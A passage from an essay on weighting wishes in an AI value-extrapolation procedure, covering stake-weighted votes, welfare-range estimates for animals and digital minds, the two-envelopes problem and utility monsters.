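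Weighting the votes by stakes would prevent this. Suppose there are two options, A and B, and uᵢ(x) is the welfare of being i under option x, in a unit that means the same for everyone. Each being votes for the option that is better for it, with weight |uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)|. The option with more total welfare then wins.

The proof takes two lines. Let P be the beings that are better off under A, and Q the beings that are better off under B. (The rest have a weight of zero.) A wins if its supporters' weights add up to more than its opponents':

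Σ over P of [uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)] > Σ over Q of [uᵢ(B) − uᵢ(A)]

Moving the right-hand side to the left reverses its sign, so that every being now contributes uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B):

Σ over everyone of [uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)] > 0

This is true exactly when total welfare is higher under A. Suppose five residents of a block of flats can afford either a lift or a garden, and one of them, Nora, uses a wheelchair.

| | Welfare with lift | Welfare with garden | Vote | Weight |
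|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 9 | 1 | Lift | 8 |
| Omar | 5 | 6 | Garden | 1 |
| Pia | 4 | 6 | Garden | 2 |
| Quinn | 7 | 8 | Garden | 1 |
| Rosa | 3 | 5 | Garden | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 26 | | Lift 8, garden 6 |

The garden wins a head count 4 to 1, but the lift wins the weighted vote 8 to 6. The margin of 2 is also the difference in total welfare between the two.

The result depends on measuring everyone's welfare in comparable units. If someone had recorded Nora's welfare in units twice as large, her figures would be 4.5 and 0.5, her weight would be 4, and the garden would win. The 0-to-1 scale used for equal weighting can't provide a common unit, because with two options it makes all the stakes equal. Stake weighting needs a second measurement of welfare, in something like the shared unit that Caradonna and Raines looked for.

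The case for weighted votes also depends on accurate votes. If Nora wrongly believes the garden would be better for her, her weight of 8 goes to the wrong side and the garden wins by 14 to 0. Extrapolation should help, since it is meant to remove mistakes. Unselfish voters are less of a problem because, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out, people who vote for the common good mostly add to the majority for the better option. Berndt Rasmussen considers voters who are unselfish, mistaken or strategic, and argues that the case for weighted votes still holds under weaker assumptions about how people vote.

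Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general version that can favour the worse off. They apply a function f, which flattens out as welfare rises, to each person's welfare and weight each person by the difference in f between the two options. If f is the square root, a person who goes from 1 to 4 has a stake of 1, and so does a person who goes from 100 to 121, although the second gains seven times as much. The option with the higher sum of f-transformed welfare then wins.

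Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people still need to vote when their stakes are known precisely, because a stake gives only the size of a person's interest, not its direction. A government may know that a decision matters greatly to some group without knowing which option the group prefers. This is a good reason for governments to hold votes, but an AI that extrapolates wishes would know both the size and the direction. It could skip the vote, add up everyone's welfare and reach the same result. With exact stakes and votes that follow interests, stake weighting is a way of maximising total welfare (or a sum that favours the worse off), and anyone who objects to that goal should object to the weights too.

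### How one terrible option changes the stakes

With more than two options, a stake has no single obvious definition. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, suggests defining a person's stake as the largest difference in value between their possible outcomes. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, ask whether someone with utilities of 1, 1 and 0 for three options has more at stake than someone with 1, 0 and 0. Their stakes are equal by Tännsjö's measure, but the first person has twice as much at stake if we add up the utilities, another measure the paper considers.

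Tännsjö's measure has an awkward consequence. Suppose the landlord adds a third option, letting the ground floor to a nightclub directly under Quinn's bed. Quinn's welfare would fall to −20, and everyone else would be as well off as under the worse of the first two options.

| | Lift | Garden | Nightclub | Stake with two options | Stake with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 9 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
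| Omar | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Pia | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Quinn | 7 | 8 | −20 | 1 | 28 |
| Rosa | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If each resident votes for their favourite option with the new weights, the garden beats the lift by 33 to 8. Nobody's welfare under the lift or the garden has changed, and nobody wants the nightclub. But Quinn's horror of the nightclub now adds weight to Quinn's mild preference for the garden. A landlord who wanted the garden could get it by threatening to let in the nightclub.

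Brighouse and Fleurbaey avoid this by measuring stakes separately for each pair of options. Quinn's weight is 1 when the choice is between the lift and the garden, and 27 when it is between the lift and the nightclub. The lift again comes first, and their theorem guarantees that these pairwise votes form a consistent ranking.

The AI could also weight full ratings rather than votes for a favourite. It rescales each being's welfare to run from 0 to 1 over the options on offer, and multiplies by that being's stake over the same options:

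(bestᵢ − worstᵢ) × (uᵢ(x) − worstᵢ) / (bestᵢ − worstᵢ) = uᵢ(x) − worstᵢ

Weighting by stake cancels the rescaling, which leaves each being's welfare minus a constant. The totals are 35 for the lift, 33 for the garden and 0 for the nightclub, so the lift still wins by 2.

The cancellation works only if the scale and the stake cover the same options. In the kindergarten example, losing one toy among a thousand was already trivial on a scale that covered every possible option. Multiplying by stakes would count that fact twice. If two beings had equally long scales, and one had double the other's stake, the one with the larger stake would get four times the influence.

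An AI that knew only rankings and stakes would have to accept larger errors. Flanigan and colleagues compare the total welfare from the winning option with that from the best option, assuming that no utility is negative. Without information about stakes, a voting rule that doesn't use chance can do arbitrarily badly. With stakes and m options, such a rule can guarantee at most 1/m of the achievable welfare, and counting first choices weighted by stake achieves this. Rules that pick the winner partly by lottery can guarantee closer to 1/√m. With a hundred options, the best guarantee is therefore 1% without chance and roughly 10% with it. These are worst cases, but they show how much the result for two options depends on there being only two.

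### Wishes about other people's lives

Arrhenius imagines being so disgusted by someone else's choice of lewd literature or bedroom activities that it seriously harms his well-being. He thinks this harm should give him no power over the other person's choices. Angell and Huseby likewise assume that any reasonable version of the all-affected principle needs a moral filter to exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others.

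Weighting people by their stakes doesn't by itself protect a person's control over her own life. Suppose a reader would lose 10 units of welfare if she had to give up her novels, and a thousand neighbours would each gain 0.1 from knowing she had. The neighbours' combined stake is 100 units, so they outweigh her. Robert Nozick raised a similar difficulty with the example of a woman choosing among four suitors, whose lives her choice will change considerably. Arrhenius replies that the principle can give people different kinds of influence, so the woman can have a veto while the suitors can try to influence her in other ways, such as by sending flowers. This is sensible, but it relies on a veto, which isn't a weight proportional to a stake.

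It would be simpler to count only each being's own welfare and leave out all wishes about others. The woman who wants hens to live free of cages would then have a stake in cages only if they made her own life worse. The hens would still have their own stake, and the AI would no longer count their welfare twice.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest that animals might belong with young children and others who cannot fully represent themselves. They would give such a being's share of power to the trustee most likely to represent its interests correctly. A trustee would represent a hen's interests, so Yudkowsky's worry about god-emperors would not arise.

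But counting only welfare discards much of what extrapolation was meant to discover. Suppose people, after long reflection, would all want the AI to leave a distant, lifeless galaxy untouched, though nobody will ever visit it. Nobody's welfare is at stake, so every weight is zero and the unanimous wish doesn't count. A designer who wants it to count has to treat caring as a kind of stake, and then explain why the disgusted neighbours' caring is different.

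### One permanent decision about the future

A superintelligence might permanently determine the shape of the future, and everyone alive would have an enormous stake in that decision. If their stakes were also roughly equal, weighting by stake would give roughly the same result as weighting by head.

Stakes would differ greatly, though, between beings with different lifespans. Suppose two futures differ by one unit of welfare a year for every being. A person with ten years to live has a stake of 10, and a person with sixty years has a stake of 60. A digital mind that will run for 6,000 years has a stake of 6,000, as much as a hundred people with sixty years left. A defender of this weighting can say that a year of welfare counts the same whoever lives it. The hundred people may still feel it is unfair that one machine counts as much as all of them because it will last longer.

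People with few years left might get more weight if the AI could lengthen human lives. If one option gives every person 6,000 years, someone with ten years left has as much to gain from it as anyone, and far more than ten years' welfare to lose if the AI chooses something else. On Tännsjö's measure, merely having this option on the list increases her weight in the whole decision. If the list covered everything physically possible, a being's stake would be its welfare range multiplied by roughly how long it could be made to live. Measuring stakes separately for each pair of futures avoids this, because her weight in the choice between two futures then depends only on how her life would go in those two.

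Some beings will exist only if the AI chooses one option over another. The stake formula requires a being's welfare under both options, but a being that never exists has no welfare level. This is a version of the non-identity problem, made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A large policy change affects who marries whom and when they conceive children. Tännsjö quotes Parfit's estimate that after three centuries there may be nobody alive who would have been born whichever policy was chosen.

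Tännsjö concludes that major political decisions don't affect people in the far future, in the ordinary sense of "affect". If we bury nuclear waste carelessly, the people living near it in five hundred years will exist only because of a history that included our carelessness. As long as their lives are worth living, they can't say that a safer policy would have been better for them. Burying the waste carelessly may still be wrong, but not because those people had a stake in the decision. On this view, almost everyone who lives in the future the AI chooses would have zero weight in the choice. That is an odd result for a rule whose appeal was that it gave a say to those who would live with the consequences.

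The alternative is to count non-existence as 0, so that a being with a good life has a stake in being created. Tännsjö tries this with a choice between ten billion very happy people and eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If the possible people voted by head, the eleven billion would win. If a very happy life is worth 80 and a barely good one is worth 1, the stakes are 800 billion against 11 billion, and the happy population wins. But 1,000 billion people with barely good lives would have 1,000 billion at stake and would outweigh the happy population. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

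Tännsjö is a total utilitarian and accepts the conclusion, though he expects that many people won't. He also finds representing possible people too fanciful. For decisions about the far future, he would have the present generation try to find the morally right answer instead of adding up interests. In a value-extrapolation procedure, this would mean consulting people's considered wishes about a future they will not live to see, which a welfare-only stake excludes.

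Stake weighting also changes the incentive to copy digital minds. In the choice between a nature reserve and a data centre, thirty instances that merely like data centres have no welfare at stake and get no weight. If they would run in the data centre but be shut down without it, each may have a great deal at stake. An owner who wanted to win would therefore create minds whose lives depend on the result. If uncreated minds also have stakes, the owner doesn't need to build them first, because the future happiness of a million planned minds would count in favour of the plan to create them.

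### The objection from political equality

People distrust unequal votes for good reasons. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recall that older voting systems excluded people without property, partly on the theory that only taxpayers had a stake in politics. They also recall that John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the educated, which they reject because knowing more doesn't give anyone a right to represent other people's interests. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* reports that political theorists widely consider equal weight for each individual's opinion to be the defining feature of democracy. Anyone who shares that view may suspect that weighting by stakes will become another excuse to give some people less say.

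Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca argued in 2014 for a version of the all-affected principle that gives everyone the same total voting power, which they can divide among the decisions that affect them. Someone with property in two countries could vote in both, but only by splitting one vote between them. Goodin and Tanasoca object to weighting votes in proportion to stakes because that would give more power to people with more property to protect.

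Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that the argument from equal respect to equal votes assumes roughly equal stakes. If stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people who hardly care overrule people whose lives will change, which hardly seems to respect the people overruled. Angell and Huseby agree, and deny that proportional weights would give the rich control of politics. A billionaire may stand to make a fortune from a factory, but a few poor people who would lose a site central to their traditional way of life may have a stronger interest in stopping it. They also argue that autonomy, or control over one's own life, matters more for people who have little of it. They concede that some rich people would sometimes have more influence than some poor people.

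They think equalizing people's total power is also unfair. Albert votes in France and Brita in Sweden, and both fall in love with Australians, so both have an interest in Australia's border rules. France is the more powerful country, so Albert already has more power over the world. To even this out, Goodin and Tanasoca's rule would give him less say than Brita in Australia, although the border rules affect his life just as much as hers.

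When there is only one decision, people have nothing else to use their voting power on, so Goodin and Tanasoca's rule gives everyone one equal vote. Proportional weights also lose some of their appeal. In the pub example, each group would give way on two questions it hardly cared about and win the one it cared about most. Angell and Huseby use a similar example, with three voters and three decisions. But if an AI decides once and permanently, people with small stakes lose and get no later question on which they could win. The AI could reduce this problem by dividing the future into many smaller questions, as far as they can be separated.

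Angell and Huseby also object to the version that favours the worse off, because people disagree about what justice requires and building one answer into the weights prevents them from deciding the question themselves. This objection has some force for an AI, whose designers would have to choose the function f before anybody's extrapolated views on justice were available. Angell and Huseby also claim, less convincingly, that two equally well-off people would get equal weights even if a decision affected one hugely and the other barely. The weights in Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem depend on how much a person's situation changes, so the person with more to lose would get the larger weight.

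### Who measures the stakes

Before a weighted vote, somebody has to decide how much each voter stands to gain or lose. The political theorist Frederick Whelan argued that if this earlier decision must also be democratic, it needs its own electorate, and so on without end. Arrhenius denies that the earlier decision calls for a vote, because finding out whom a policy affects requires a theory of which effects count and evidence about the consequences. Similarly, he says, no utilitarian thinks we should discover what well-being is by applying the utilitarian principle.

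This stops the regress, but it gives considerable power to whoever does the measuring. In the nuclear example, the American government might estimate how much the fallout would harm Mexicans. In a value-extrapolation procedure, the AI would make the estimates, using a theory of welfare that its designers had chosen or taught it. A designer who wouldn't openly give herself a hundred votes could get a similar result from a theory on which people like her have a hundred times as much to lose.

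Flanigan and colleagues explore a way for voters to reveal their own stakes. Each voter gets a fixed amount of voting power to spread over several elections, and uses more of it where the result matters more to her. But this works only if there are several elections, and its guarantees get worse as voters' total stakes across them become less equal. Those totals would be very unequal for a human and a digital mind with 6,000 years ahead of it.

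Rough estimates may be good enough in some cases. Flanigan and colleagues give the example of a city where 10% of residents are tenants at risk of losing their homes, and 90% are homeowners worried about property prices. Each tenant gains 100 if the city allows taller buildings, and each homeowner gains 1 if it doesn't. For every hundred residents, the tenants' stakes total 1,000 and the homeowners' total 90. If an official underestimated each tenant's stake tenfold, at 10, the tenants' total would still be larger, at 100 to 90. The error could easily be much larger when comparing a person's stake with an ant's, since the official would first need some idea of how well or badly an ant's life can go.

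## Weight by estimated capacity for welfare

To compare a person's stake with an ant's, the AI needs a measure of how well or badly each life can go. Capacity weighting uses this measure, called the welfare range, as a multiplier, with a human's range set at 1.

Under equal weights, one ant that stood to lose half of its scale outweighed a family of four who each stood to lose a tenth of theirs. Nobody has a good estimate of an ant's range, but suppose it is 0.013, a published estimate for the black soldier fly. The ant's weighted loss is then 0.5 × 0.013 = 0.0065, against 0.4 for the family, so the family gets its house unless at least 62 ants each stand to lose as much. A later estimate for the same fly is 0.073, which would lower that threshold to 11 ants.

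### Capacity is not stake

A being can have a wide welfare range but very little at stake. Suppose a woman gets tea under option x and coffee, which she likes slightly less, under option y. Three hens stay in cages under x and move to a barn under y. Suppose each hen's welfare range is 0.332, a published estimate for chickens.

If the 0-to-1 scale covers only x and y, the woman's preference counts for 1 and the hens' for 3 × 0.332 = 0.996, so the hens stay in their cages and she gets her cup of tea. If each scale instead runs from the worst welfare the being can have to the best, the tea raises the woman's welfare by perhaps 0.0001, and leaving the cage might raise each hen's by 0.125. The hens' weighted total is then 3 × 0.332 × 0.125, or about 0.12, which outweighs the woman's 0.0001.

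On the wider scale, a being's stake at a given time is its welfare range multiplied by the share of that range it gains or loses. Capacity weighting then gives the same result as stake weighting for any choice that affects only the beings' own welfare, and the welfare range can be used to measure stakes across species. The two schemes differ when the scale covers only the available options, as in the first version of the tea example, and when beings have wishes about things other than their own lives.

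The research organisation Rethink Priorities uses welfare ranges to measure stakes, and illustrates this with caged hens. In its example, human welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5, a tenth of the human range. A hen in a conventional cage is at −2.5, about half as badly off as a hen can be. In a cage-free system she is at −1.25, a gain of 1.25 units. If a year of healthy human life is worth 50 units, forty hens that spend a year cage-free instead of caged together gain as much as one person gains from a year of healthy life.

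The width of a welfare range doesn't determine where its neutral point lies. If the hen's welfare ran from −9 to 1, the range would still be 10 units and her capacity weight would still be 0.1, but the same move would gain her 2.25 units instead of 1.25. The capacity weights discussed here also leave out lifespan. Rethink Priorities reserves the phrase "capacity for welfare" for the range multiplied by lifespan, so an animal with half our range that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the capacity of a person who lives for 80.

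### From traits to a number

In 2023 Rethink Priorities published estimated welfare ranges for eleven farmed species, from pigs to silkworms. According to *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?* (2025), almost every post about animal welfare on the forum where it appeared quotes these estimates.

The estimates assume hedonism, the theory that welfare consists entirely of pleasant and unpleasant experiences. They also assume unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Under hedonism, an animal's welfare range depends only on how intense its best and worst feelings can be. Friendship, understanding and achievement widen the human range only if they make our feelings more intense. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that another theory of welfare would change the gap between humans and animals less than tenfold,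 because pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare even if they aren't all of it. Hedonism still fits awkwardly with a value-extrapolation procedure, because the procedure works with wishes.

Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, so the researchers asked what feelings are for. Pleasure and pain might mark things as good or bad, let an animal compare its options on a single scale, or help it learn. On any of these theories, animals that represent the world in more detail, make more complex decisions or have richer emotions might also feel more intensely. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* lists more than 90 traits that could be evidence of this. One is reversal learning, the ability to switch to a different behavior when the old one stops bringing a reward.

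Specialists read the scientific literature and judged whether each species has each trait. Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* describes how a simulation turns these judgements into ranges.

1. Give each judgement a probability. For "likely no", the program draws a number at random between 0 and 0.25. For "lean no" it draws between 0.25 and 0.5, for "lean yes" between 0.5 and 0.75, and for "likely yes" between 0.75 and 1. "Unknown" gets 0.
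2. Toss a coin with that probability to decide whether the animal has the trait, and repeat the whole exercise 10,000 times.
3. In each run, add up the animal's traits, counting those that the researchers trust most five times over. Divide by the human total, on the assumption that humans have every trait.
4. Adjust for how fast the animal may experience time.
5. Multiply by the probability that the animal is sentient at all.

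The result of the third step depends heavily on the choice of model. An animal with half the human total gets a range of 0.5 if its total is divided by the human total, but 0.125 if both totals are cubed first. The researchers used eight such models and weighted them equally. The published figures also include a ninth model, which sets an animal's range equal to its number of neurons divided by a human's.

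The fourth step uses the frequency at which a flickering light begins to look steady. Some animals still see flicker at frequencies where we see steady light, which might mean that they have more experience per second. Jason Schukraft, who had studied this for the organisation, estimated a roughly 70% chance that species differ in their rate of experience in a morally relevant way, and a roughly 40% chance that flicker tracks that rate. Multiplying these gives about 28%, so an animal whose threshold is twice ours has its welfare range increased by about 28%.

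For the fifth step, the program starts from earlier researchers' estimates of how likely each animal is to be sentient. It then raises the probability if the animal shows more traits than humans can display unconsciously. Duffy calls one exponent in the formula for this adjustment somewhat arbitrary. The median probabilities are 0.97 for pigs, 0.90 for chickens, 0.42 for bees, 0.33 for salmon and 0.22 for black soldier flies.

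This last step also limits the harm from including non-sentient beings by mistake under a proposal as broad as Moret's. If weights are proportional to the chance of sentience, a thousand beings that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being sentient together count as much as one being that is certainly sentient.

### The estimates and their revision

In the table below, the medians and percentiles come from Rethink Priorities, and the 2023 means and neuron ratios come from Duffy. The means in the next-to-last column come from the project's book, *Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer 2024). All values are fractions of the human figure, and the ranges include a discount for doubt about sentience.

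| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean, 2023 | Mean, book | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.484 | 0.44 | 0.0054 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.326 | 0.40 | 0.0024 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 0.349 | 0.27 | 0.0054 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.175 | 0.24 | 0.00016 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.190 | 0.27 | 0.000001 |
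| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.044 | 0.073 | 0.000004 |

The intervals are very wide, partly because the models give different estimates. A pig's fifth percentile is 0.005 because one of the nine models relies on neuron counts alone. Removing that model raises it to 0.199 but barely changes the median. The values above 1 come mostly from a model that assumes simpler minds suffer more intensely because they can't put a bad experience in context. Some rankings also look odd. Bees have a higher median (0.071) than salmon (0.056), which the researchers themselves find implausible, but they left the result alone because they knew no principled way to correct it.

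The estimate for shrimp rose almost ninefold, from a median of 0.031 in 2023 to a mean of 0.27 in the book. Much of that rise comes from comparing a median with a mean, since the 2023 mean was already 0.19. The mean is higher because it reflects the small chance that shrimp feel a great deal, which the median largely ignores. An AI that maximises expected value would use the mean, so for shrimp the choice between median and mean matters more than the revision does.

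The book replaces the nine models with three. An equality model gives every species the human range and gets 10% of the weight. A neurophysiological model, which uses neuron counts and densities, gets 30%. A simple additive model, which counts 48 behavioural traits, gets 60%. The equality model alone therefore adds 0.1 to every species' mean before the discount for sentience, which partly explains why even a fly's estimate isn't tiny.

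Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, criticises the additive model in particular. The model treats traits as present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos both count as social, although a bonobo's social life is probably far more complex. Its results also depend on how many traits the researchers thought to list. With 5,000 traits instead of 48, cognitively sophisticated animals would probably outscore the others by more. Neglected species also score low because nobody has studied them. Fischer, who led the project, agreed with all these limitations but replied that they affect the estimates in different directions. Better data would probably raise the figures for fish and flies, and treating traits as matters of degree would lower some others. He called the models toys that nobody should trust on their own.

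The numbers depend more on a prior assumption than on the observed traits, which is probably the most important thing for a designer to know about them. Replying to Brobin, Fischer explains that the team required evidence for any difference between species, because hedonism gives little reason to expect large differences. Someone who presumes instead that a fly's feelings are negligible until shown otherwise could accept every observation in the trait table and still reach much smaller ranges.

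Rethink Priorities' broader judgements are more cautious than the table. It gives a 65% chance that humans and the farmed vertebrates it studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of each other, assuming hedonism and that the animals are sentient. It gives a 60% chance that the invertebrates are within a factor of a hundred of the farmed vertebrates. These are weak claims, and an AI that knew a chicken's weight only to within a factor of ten could reach opposite decisions at the two ends of that range.

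A value-extrapolation procedure that included every sentient being would also need weights for species outside the table. Grilo (2025), in *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, tried to extend the method to simpler organisms. One of the 2023 models gives equal weight to 37 traits related to pleasure and pain. A trait judged "likely no" is present in an eighth of the runs on average, so a single such judgement gives any organism, however simple, a welfare range of at least 0.125/37 = 0.0034 in that model. Fischer answered that the models were never meant for beings whose chance of sentience is extremely low, that he had no precise cutoff for "extremely low", and that the team now stands behind only what is in the book. That is a fair defence of the research, but it leaves the designer of an all-inclusive procedure without weights for most of the living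 world, where small errors matter most because small ranges are multiplied by huge populations.

### Counting neurons instead

Neuron count looks like a less arbitrary measure, because scientists can estimate it for any animal with a nervous system without judging which traits matter. It also gives much lower weights. By neuron count alone, a chicken's welfare range is 0.0024, so it takes about 410 chickens, rather than three, to match one person. For shrimp, the number is about a million.

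The link between neuron count and feeling is uncertain. Many neurons may serve functions, such as arithmetic, that don't affect how much pain a being feels. Brobin adds that neurons differ in size, firing rate and number of connections, so two brains with equal counts could have very different welfare ranges. Adam Shriver, who examined the question for the project, found no straightforward evidence that relative neuron counts predict the abilities relevant to welfare.

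Estimates based on neurons and on traits can be combined. Grilo takes their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which gives 0.029 for a chicken and 0.00017 for a shrimp. He also finds that raising an animal's neuron ratio to the power of 0.188 reproduces the book's estimates fairly well, explaining about 79% of the variation in them. With so small a power, an animal needs roughly 200,000 times as many neurons to have ten times the range. Trait counts and neuron counts therefore give a fairly similar order of species but different distances between them, and a weight has to specify those distances.

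### Equal ranges, or ranges nobody can compare

The philosopher Tatjana Višak has argued that welfare ranges may not differ between species. One argument for this view measures each animal's welfare against what is possible for that animal, so a hen doing as well as any hen could is at the top of the scale, as is a person doing as well as any person could. Another argument starts from evolution. If feelings exist to steer behaviour, each species needs a scale from very good to very bad, and greater intelligence doesn't obviously require a wider one.

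If Višak is right, capacity weighting gives every being equal weight, including the ant. Fischer devotes a chapter of the book to arguing against her. Measuring each being against its own potential has at least one serious difficulty. Suppose a brain injury leaves a woman able to feel only mild pleasures, and she enjoys those as fully as she now can. Measured against her new potential, she is at the top of her scale and has lost nothing. The evolutionary argument avoids this difficulty, but it needs the further premise that feelings are equally strong across species. The need to steer behaviour doesn't show this, because an animal can rank its options correctly with either faint or overwhelming feelings.

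Rethink Priorities' *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results* argues that finding chickens and humans to have about the same capacity for welfare at any given time wouldn't alone prove that a method had failed, because given hedonism such a result is less surprising than it sounds.

The philosopher Heather Browning raises a more basic doubt. She imagines a zoo manager who can buy either new logs for ten lungfish to hide among or a heated rock for a lion, and who wants to choose whichever improves welfare more. Animal welfare science has ways to measure how each animal is faring, but no established way to compare the lungfish's result with the lion's.

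*Welfare comparisons within and across species* traces this to two sources of variation that the data can't separate. Suppose a stress hormone rises twice as much in one animal as in another. The first animal may be twice as distressed, or it may be equally distressed and have a body that produces twice as much of the hormone. To choose between these explanations, a researcher has to assume that the two animals are similar in the relevant way, which is safer for two lions than for a lion and a lungfish. The trait table depends on an assumption of this kind, that a trait indicates about as much feeling in a bee as in a pig.

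The problem also arises between people. An AI that measured every individual's range would give less influence to a woman whose illness had dulled her feelings, which many people would find outrageous. It could instead use one average range for each species, but then an unusually sensitive hen would get the same weight as any other hen. That conflicts with the case for capacity weights, which was that they depend on what a being can feel and not on its species.

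### The two-envelopes problem

Suppose that, after doing its best, the AI still gives a 50% chance that a chicken's welfare range is 0.01 of a human's and a 50% chance that the two are equal. It could average the two ratios, but the result depends on whether the human's range or the chicken's is the unit.

| | Chicken, in human units | Human, in chicken units |
|---|---|---|
| Low hypothesis | 0.01 | 100 |
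| High hypothesis | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.505 | 50.5 |
| Resulting weight of a chicken | 0.505 | 0.020 |

If the AI can prevent a welfare loss for either one person or ten chickens, and the loss is the same fraction of each individual's welfare range, it helps the chickens under the first calculation (5.05 to 1) and the person under the second (50.5 to 10), even though both calculations use the same hypotheses and probabilities.

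The name comes from an older puzzle. You hold one of two envelopes and know that one contains twice as much money as the other. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold double or half of what you have, so swapping gains you 25% on average. But the same reasoning applies after you swap, so you would keep swapping forever. In both cases the mistake, or at least the danger, is using a unit whose size may differ between the hypotheses. A parcel of unknown weight doesn't raise this problem, because a kilogram is the same however heavy the parcel is.

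One solution is to hold the human range fixed. We know what human pain and pleasure are like from our own lives, and we are uncertain how much of the same thing a chicken has. The right average is then 0.505. Rethink Priorities reports all its estimates as fractions of a human's range, so its means depend on this choice. In chicken units, any chance that chickens feel nothing makes a human worth infinitely many chickens on average, which can't be a sensible basis for weights.

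Human units are harder to justify if some of the uncertainty is about humans. On one unusual hypothesis, which the organisation considered and rejected, a single brain may contain more than one subject of experience. If a human brain had a hundred subjects and a chicken's had one, the natural approach would be to use the chicken as the unit and treat the human's capacity for welfare as the unknown. Appealing to our own experience to justify human units is also peculiar in an extrapolation procedure, because an extrapolated chicken could object that it knows chicken pain from the inside.

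A better solution in principle is for the AI to estimate both ranges, the human's and the chicken's, under each hypothesis on a scale that belongs to neither species. If the low hypothesis means that chickens feel very little, the chicken's weight is 0.505. If it means that humans feel a hundred times as much as anyone thought, the weight is 0.020. Intermediate cases give weights between these. For example, if the two ranges always add up to the same total, the human averages 0.745 of it and the chicken 0.255, so the chicken's weight is 0.34. This removes the paradox, but the AI has to know how much a human feels in absolute terms, and nobody has proposed a way to measure that.

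The geometric mean does not depend on the choice of unit. For 0.01 and 1 it is 0.1, and in chicken units it is 10, which gives the same ratio between chickens and humans. Medians share this property whenever the middle value is unique, which is a point in favour of the published medians. But neither is an expected value. A 1% chance that chickens feel nothing makes the geometric mean 0. A being with a 51% chance of feeling nothing and a 49% chance of feeling as much as we do has a median of 0, so it would get no weight.

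Instead of averaging the weights, the AI could also allocate half of the resources according to each hypothesis, as in a bargain between two parties. That would prevent the choice of unit from determining the whole allocation. It would also guarantee that half of the resources were allocated according to a false hypothesis, even where the AI could do much more good by concentrating them.

Fixing the human unit is the most defensible of these options when the doubts are about chickens, as they mostly are in the trait table. But whoever builds the procedure still has to choose a unit, and here that choice changes a chicken's weight by a factor of 25, more than any revision of the published estimates has.

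### A squirrel before and after extrapolation

Extrapolation changes the minds whose capacities the AI is supposed to measure. A squirrel that knew more and had reflected for a long time would understand its situation, plan years ahead and perhaps have opinions about things far outside its life, so it would no longer have a squirrel's capacities. Suppose, for illustration, that the real squirrel's welfare range is 0.2 and its extrapolated counterpart's would be 0.9. The AI has to decide which of the two should weight the squirrel's wishes.

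The argument for a weight of 0.2 is that the real squirrel will live with the result. The AI changes only its model of the squirrel's mind, so the animal that will be fed or go hungry still has its original welfare range. This seems right for wishes about the squirrel's own life, but it is harder to justify for the wish about the galaxies. That wish comes from a mind that can reason roughly as well as ours, and the AI would discount it by 80% because the real squirrel can't feel as much as we can.

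Using 0.9 creates a different problem, because the minds may become more alike the further the AI extrapolates them, which would move the weights towards equality. A designer might choose capacity weights to keep insects from dominating, but a sufficiently extrapolated insect would have a welfare range close to a human's. The designer could then control how much insects count by choosing how long the insects reflect, a setting meant for another purpose.

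It may be possible for extrapolation to add knowledge without adding feeling, as one might argue it should, but the existing estimates of welfare range can't represent this. They are based partly on an animal's ability to learn, represent the world and make complex decisions, and extrapolation gives the squirrel more of those abilities. The reflective squirrel would therefore score nearly as high as a human on the trait count, but reflection would narrow its range on the model in which simple minds suffer more because they can't put pain in context.

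The definition is also ambiguous. A range covers the best and worst welfare a being *can* have, and a superintelligence might be able to rebuild a squirrel's brain so that it felt as much as any creature could. If "can" includes this, every being has the same range and all the weights are equal. Fischer discusses what "can" should mean in the book. The 2023 estimates set the top of the human scale at the average welfare of an average person in full health, which is presumably well below the most intense pleasure a human body allows. The most workable rule for an AI is probably to measure each being's range with the brain the being has when the AI decides, and to apply the resulting weight only to the being's wishes about its own welfare. The AI would need another way to weight the being's other wishes.

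### Beings that can feel more than we do

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the utility monster in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains more from anything it consumes than everyone else loses by giving it up, so maximising total welfare means letting it consume everything, including people.

Capacity weighting has the same weakness. Suppose a thousand people, each with a welfare range of 1, disagree with one digital mind whose range is 5,000. If the scale covers only the two options, the mind wins by 5,000 to 1,000, even if it hardly cares. If the scale runs from each being's worst possible welfare to its best, the result also depends on how much of its range each would lose. If each person would lose 0.9 of their range and the mind 0.1 of its own, the people win by 900 to 500. But if the mind would lose 0.2, it wins by 1,000 to 900, and the people's lives go almost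 as badly as they can to spare the mind a setback that is fairly modest by its own standards.

Derek Parfit doubted that we can imagine a being whose life is millions of times as good as ours. Shulman and Bostrom made the idea less fanciful in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), which describes super-beneficiaries, beings that are superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being. A digital mind might run much faster than a brain, feel more intense pleasures than any that evolution produced, or spend nearly all its time near the top of its range. It might also need few resources to stay happy. Needing few resources would make it more efficient without increasing its capacity weight, but speed and intensity would increase the weight directly. For a mind that ran a thousand times as fast as ours, the adjustment for rate of experience would multiply its welfare range by about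 281, even with only a 28% chance that the rate matters.

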